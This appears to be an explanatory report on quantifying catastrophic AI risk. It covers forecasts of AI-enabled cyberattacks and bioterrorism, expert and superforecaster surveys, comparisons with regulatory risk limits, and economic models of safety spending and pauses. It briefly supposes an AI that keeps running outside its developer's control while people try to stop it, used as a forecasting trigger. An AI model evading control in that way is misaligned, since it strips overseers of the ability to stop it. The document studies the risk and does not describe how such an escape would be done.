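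Current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine types of attack, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Most of these estimates came from a language model simulating five different experts, because human experts are hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 and got nine, who worked on only one type, ransomware against smaller companies. For that type, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two types in which AI seemed to reduce the damage may be partly an artefact, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original data, which cut off the most expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

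Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who have the skills, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try and the chance that an attempt turns into an epidemic. A sixth input, the number of deaths, turns the result into expected harm. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures:

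| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Without this AI help | With it, and no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers (median) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals, so Righetti is 90% sure the true figure lies inside his. The top of his range with AI help is nearly 90 times the bottom. The top of his range without AI, 1.4%, is above his central estimate with it. The most uncertain inputs, such as how many people would ever try, affect both columns, so this overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. He can be more confident that this kind of AI would multiply the risk several times over than about the size of the risk.

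The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found a similar increase. In its survey of 46 experts, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The agreement is encouraging, but the two surveys aren't fully independent, because the Institute also helped run Righetti's survey of reviewers.

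Righetti's estimate meets most of the requirements for a good one. It has a defined event, a yearly rate, a stated level of safeguards and a range with a clear meaning. He also states what would trigger the higher figure. Part of the trigger is a randomised trial in which AI help raises the share of science graduates who can make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, so a much smaller effect would weaken the case for that figure. However, his estimate covers only one kind of misuse, and an epidemic of the size he expects, about 2.5 million deaths, would be far below the thresholds that forecasting panels use for a global catastrophe.

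Nobody has produced a comparable model for loss of control, which has no standard catalogue of steps as cyberattacks do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty among the main gaps in the evidence. Carlsmith's six steps resemble an event tree, but every probability in them is a judgment, whereas a nuclear engineer can estimate how often pumps fail by counting past failures. Adding steps wouldn't help much with so little evidence, and participants in the workshop warned that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

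Jackson and colleagues recommend building several simple models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but both rank stronger laboratory security above chatbot filters, a government can still use that ranking to choose between safeguards. Models that cover only a few scenarios tend to underestimate the total risk, so they are better for comparing safeguards than for declaring a system safe.

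### "10% p(doom)", rewritten

Here is how a forecaster who had said only "10% p(doom)" might fill in the missing information. The entries are invented, and the 10% is no more accurate than any other number.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Event | More than 10% of living people die within five years, in a disaster that wouldn't have happened without AI |
| Date | The deaths begin before the end of 2050 |
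| Pace of progress | 16% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, 6% if it isn't; a 40% chance that it is |
| Safeguards | Counts on governments responding to warnings; 15% if policy stays the same |
| Misuse and loss of control | 4% and 7%, each including 1% for disasters that involve both |
| Range | 80% sure that a year of full-time study would leave the estimate between 2% and 25% |
| Reasoning and weakest step | A 30% chance that AI starts a very large disaster, and a one in three chance that nobody contains it; the second figure has the least evidence |
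| Interests and record | Works for an AI developer and owns its shares; accurate on 60 questions about AI progress, untested on questions about mass deaths |
| What would change it | Rises to 22% if, by the end of 2028, an AI keeps running outside its developer's control for a week while people try to stop it (a 20% chance); falls to 7% if this doesn't happen |

Several entries in the estimate must give the same overall probability. The figures for rapid and slower progress give 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 6% = 10%. The two steps of the reasoning give 30% × 1/3 = 10%, and the figures for the 2028 test give 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 7% = 10%. If one of these totals were 3%, the forecaster would know that some of their beliefs were inconsistent. Critics can also identify which figure they dispute. For example, someone who disputes only the one-in-three chance that people would fail to contain the disaster, and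 puts it at one in ten, gets 3%.

### Checking a published estimate

Few published estimates are as detailed as the one from LEAP's ninth round, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. It has a numerical threshold, a date and a stated pace of progress. The main uncertainty is what counts as "directly caused by AI". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters found a catastrophe without AI hard to imagine, because AI is becoming part of every route to disaster, while others saw substantial risks from non-AI routes. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, these two groups might classify it differently. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress, and part of each share must depend on how people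 assign blame.

The stated pace also covers only the years to 2030. AI could improve slowly until then and very quickly in 2031, and a forecaster would have to include that possibility in the "slow" estimate of 2%. This is reasonable for a survey, but it means the 2% isn't the risk in a world where AI stays modest until 2100.

The estimate is less clear about safeguards. Some forecasters expected warnings to lead to protective rules and others didn't, so the median combines different assumptions about policy. The panel also disagreed about government action. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU enforcement powers. Those who expected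 it later thought companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of regulation. Asking forecasters for a second estimate that assumes policy stays the same would separate their views about policy from their views about AI itself.

The 10% also combines misuse with loss of control, and a median alone doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. For cybercrime, the Institute reported both a median loss of $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress and a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more. A similar figure for catastrophe would show how worried the most worried quarter of the panel is. Separate medians for experts who work at AI companies and those who don't would help readers allow for the experts' interests.

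LEAP does better on reasoning and on what would change the figure. Judging from its forecasters' written explanations, the weakest step may be whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the threshold. Readers can also use its two conditional estimates to update, moving from 2% towards 10% as they become more confident of rapid progress. But the estimates don't show how to update after an accident. A future round could include a forecast of how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had already caused 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Forecasters who expect such an event to bring strict rules might lower their estimates, while those who see it as proof that controls are failing would raise them.

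## How does the risk compare with others, and how large must it be to justify action?

A government that accepts a risk estimate of 10% or 0.1% still has to decide how to respond. It can compare the risk with other dangers it already spends money to reduce, and weigh the cost of each safeguard against how much it would lower the risk.

### AI, nuclear war and pandemics

In LEAP's ninth round, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Under rapid progress, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI alone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

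AI's share of the total risk changes mainly because the estimated risk from AI changes. Under rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10 percentage points, leaving 5 for all other causes. Under slow progress, the median estimate of AI risk is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, other causes account for about 4.7 points. This rough calculation suggests that experts expect rapid progress to add risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

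The 2022 tournament, XPT, allows a comparison with particular dangers. These are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, with the ratio of the two columns added:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
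| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, compared with 0.01% for an AI catastrophe. The pathogen figures are less reliable because the organisers asked about pathogens only in a single survey after the tournament, as its funders worried that a debate might spread dangerous information.

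The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. Both figures are seven or eight times the superforecasters', but the AI risk is again about five times the nuclear risk. The two groups disagreed far more about how large the risks are than about which is larger. The ratio is 100 in the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2120, which are 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war.

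The 2023 statement, which company heads and researchers signed, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even the superforecasters' low estimates support that comparison, since they ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. But ranking first among small risks isn't enough to make AI a "global priority", because that also depends on how much good further spending would do.

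XPT's organisers also asked participants to divide resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers and, in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, $50 billion. Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the survey after the tournament. The Institute suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but AI risk was underfunded. All these answers date from 2022, before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since attracted much more attention and money.

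### What regulators tolerate

Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators' own limits and targets are far lower:

| Hazard | Event | Highest yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear reactor | Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| Passenger aircraft | A given type of failure that would destroy it | About 1 in 330,000 per aircraft |
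| British industrial site | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per site |
| Person living near a British industrial site | Death from the hazard | 1 in 10,000 per person |

The reactor figure is a target of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The aircraft figure is the standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, converted to an annual rate by assuming 3,000 hours of flying a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats anything above the last two rates as intolerable and a personal risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. It expects operators to reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable.

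The last row is the easiest to compare with AI risk, because any estimate of the chance of mass death can be converted into a yearly risk of death for each person. The LEAP figures in the table below are minimums, because a "global catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate | One person's yearly chance of death | Compared with the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: above 10% for extinction in ten years | Above 1% | More than 100 times |
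| Median LEAP expert, rapid progress: 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 | At least 0.014% | At least 1.4 times |
| Median LEAP expert, slow progress: 2% for a catastrophe by 2100 | At least 0.003% | At least a quarter |
| Median XPT superforecaster: 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | 0.005% | Half |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 50 times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. A chemical plant that posed this risk to its neighbours could stay open, but its owner would have to show that further precautions would cost far more than they were worth.

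Some comparisons with regulatory limits are looser. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that under many risk frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable", and that most of the AI risks in the survey of 272 experts exceeded that level. But the survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic (University of Queensland, 2026), and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. A society might reasonably tolerate a 10% chance of another Katrina but not of a million deaths.

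The comparison with reactors and factories also fails because nobody can check an estimate of AI extinction against past failures. Limits for reactors and factories rest on such data, so regulators can find out when a calculation was wrong. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate well above the American target.

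The limits also apply to events with a bounded death toll. A 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If regulators allowed the same expected loss for an event that could kill all 8.3 billion people, its yearly probability could be no higher than 1 in 830 billion. XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 1 in 1.8 million a year, which is several hundred thousand times higher. Setting a limit for extinction therefore requires judging what people would gain by taking the risk and what it would cost to reduce it, rather than scaling up the limit for a factory.

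### How much to spend

A 0.1% chance of losing 8.3 billion lives means 8.3 million expected deaths, more than the official worldwide Covid-19 toll of over seven million. Expected deaths measure the size of a danger, but a decision about a policy depends on how many of them it would prevent. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% would prevent 830,000 expected deaths.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this reasoning to estimate a budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The United States also lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting its exposure to Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

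How much it makes sense to spend depends on how well the money works. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of it is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If *s* is the share of GDP that people spend each year, then

remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−6.9*s*)).

The first dollars remove the most risk, and each further dollar also means giving up consumption that people value more. The best choice is where the two balance:

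| Risk without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Under these assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.24%. The recommended spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.67%. These calculations include only people alive today. When Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population, the recommended spending share at a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

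The weakest assumption is how effectively the money reduces risk, since nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best amount to spend falls to 5.9% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

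The large figures are hard to take literally. In the United States, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, more than any field of research could use well. The result of zero spending at a 0.1% risk is misleading too. In the formula, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes only about 7% of the removable risk, and no early measures are especially cheap. In practice, a few billion dollars for testing might do far more good per dollar, and would then be worth spending even if the risk were low. If the risk is near 1%, the model supports spending much more than the AI safety field now receives, but not a specific amount.

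### How much risk to accept for growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks when people should stop using a technology that could make them rich or kill them. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Americans' spending on safety implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should stop at once.

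Even at 1%, they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. People would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people get. They would then stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

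Much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also prevents deaths from disease, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

The simple model treats the yearly risk as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. With a coefficient of 1, it implies that people should refuse the technology if the yearly risk is 2% but use it for 40 years if the risk is 1%. A pause that let researchers halve the risk could therefore be worth far more than the growth it delayed.

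Growiec and Prettner consider a single gamble. AI takes over, and either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow by 30% a year from then on. Without AI, growth stays at 1.75%. They calculate the highest risk that a planner acting for all humanity should accept, if the planner discounts the future by 3% a year:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
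| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They prefer a coefficient of 1.5 because most studies of how people behave find a value above 1. This choice lowers the acceptable risk from nearly 1 in 2 to about 1 in 360.

The 0.28% also depends on how good the planner thinks life already is. A back-calculation from the published results suggests that the planner puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. This makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same equations raises the highest acceptable risk to about 16%. The 0.28% therefore can't serve as a safety limit, because it assumes a value of life far from what people's own choices imply.

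The estimate of what people should pay needs similar care. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner can accept such a large cut because an economy that grows by 30% a year recovers from an eightfold loss in about seven years. The result is mostly about how to divide enormous future wealth, so it is of little use in setting this year's budget. Their conclusion that the world spends too little is easier to accept. They cite an estimate that spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk was around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable.

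### Which decisions depend on the number

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can still agree on many policies. Suppose that ten years of testing, incident reporting and safety research would cost the United States $100 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk. Suppose also that a ten-year halt to AI development would cost 10% of GDP a year, or about $29 trillion in total, and remove half the risk. The table counts only the lives of the 340 million people in the United States, valued at $10 million each.

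| Policy | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, reporting and research | $0.1 trillion | $0.34 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| Ten-year halt | $29 trillion | $17 trillion | $340 trillion |

Testing, reporting and research are worth their cost at either level, and would be so down to a risk of about 0.3%. The halt is worth it only above about 1.7%, so the two groups should disagree about it even if they agree about everything else. (The benefits at 20% are too high to take literally, because the $10 million comes from choices about small risks and nobody can pay more than they own. A correction wouldn't change which policies pass.)

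This pattern fits the 2024 survey of AI researchers, who agreed far more about safety research than about the pace of development.

Testing and research can also show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%. Preparing for a halt costs much less than carrying one out. Governments could agree now on how to monitor large data centres and which test results would trigger a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has good reason to support such an agreement, since the halt would happen only if the evidence pointed towards 20%.

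### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Critics object that counting expected losses can justify almost any sacrifice. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. Nobody can tell a real one-in-a-billion danger from an invented one, so anyone with a frightening story could claim public money.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept much of this objection. They write that a prominent argument from the welfare of future generations would require people to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. They argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

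Counting only people alive today removes most of the problem, because a one in a billion chance of extinction then means about eight expected deaths, which would never justify reorganising an industry. The objection still partly applies at around 0.1%, where expected deaths are in the millions but forecasters can't reliably tell 0.1% from 0.01%. At that level, a government should want evidence beyond the forecast, such as worrying test results, before it adopts expensive measures. It should also count the small chance that a safeguard causes a disaster, because ignoring it would bias the calculation towards action.

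### What restrictions could cost

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. To prevent more deaths than it causes, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.07 percentage points. That is less than half a percent of a 20% risk, 7% of a 1% risk, and 72% of a 0.1% risk. Counting years of life instead of deaths would favour caution somewhat more, because people who die of disease are mostly old, while extinction would also kill the young. But a delay would save lives only if researchers used it to make AI safer.

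Overreaction can also replace one danger with another. After the Three Mile Island accident, the United States built few new reactors and kept burning coal, and smoke from coal plants killed thousands of people a year.

Restrictions can also concentrate power. Someone has to decide which companies may train large models and inspect the data centres of those that may not. A government could use that authority to favour its allies, and a few licensed companies could end up with no competitors. A law could reduce both problems if it had published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date. Growiec and Prettner point out that power over AI is already concentrated. They expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and think these people's careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks.

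Delay in one country may move the risk to another. Growiec and Prettner note that even if American companies agreed to slow down, the effort would fail if China and others didn't cooperate. Suppose superintelligence carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if a careful country builds it and a 15% risk if a careless rival does. If only the careful country stops, the rival builds it first and the risk triples. If both stop for five years and research halves the risk, the careful country can then build it at a 2.5% risk. Supporters of a halt therefore need to explain how the rival would be brought in and how each side would check that the other had stopped.

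A country that is well ahead can more easily act alone, since it can give up part of its lead to work on safety and still finish first. This objection also applies less to safety research than to a halt. If a laboratory publishes a better way to control AI systems, a rival that refuses to slow down can still use it, and has some reason to, since it also needs to keep control of its own systems.
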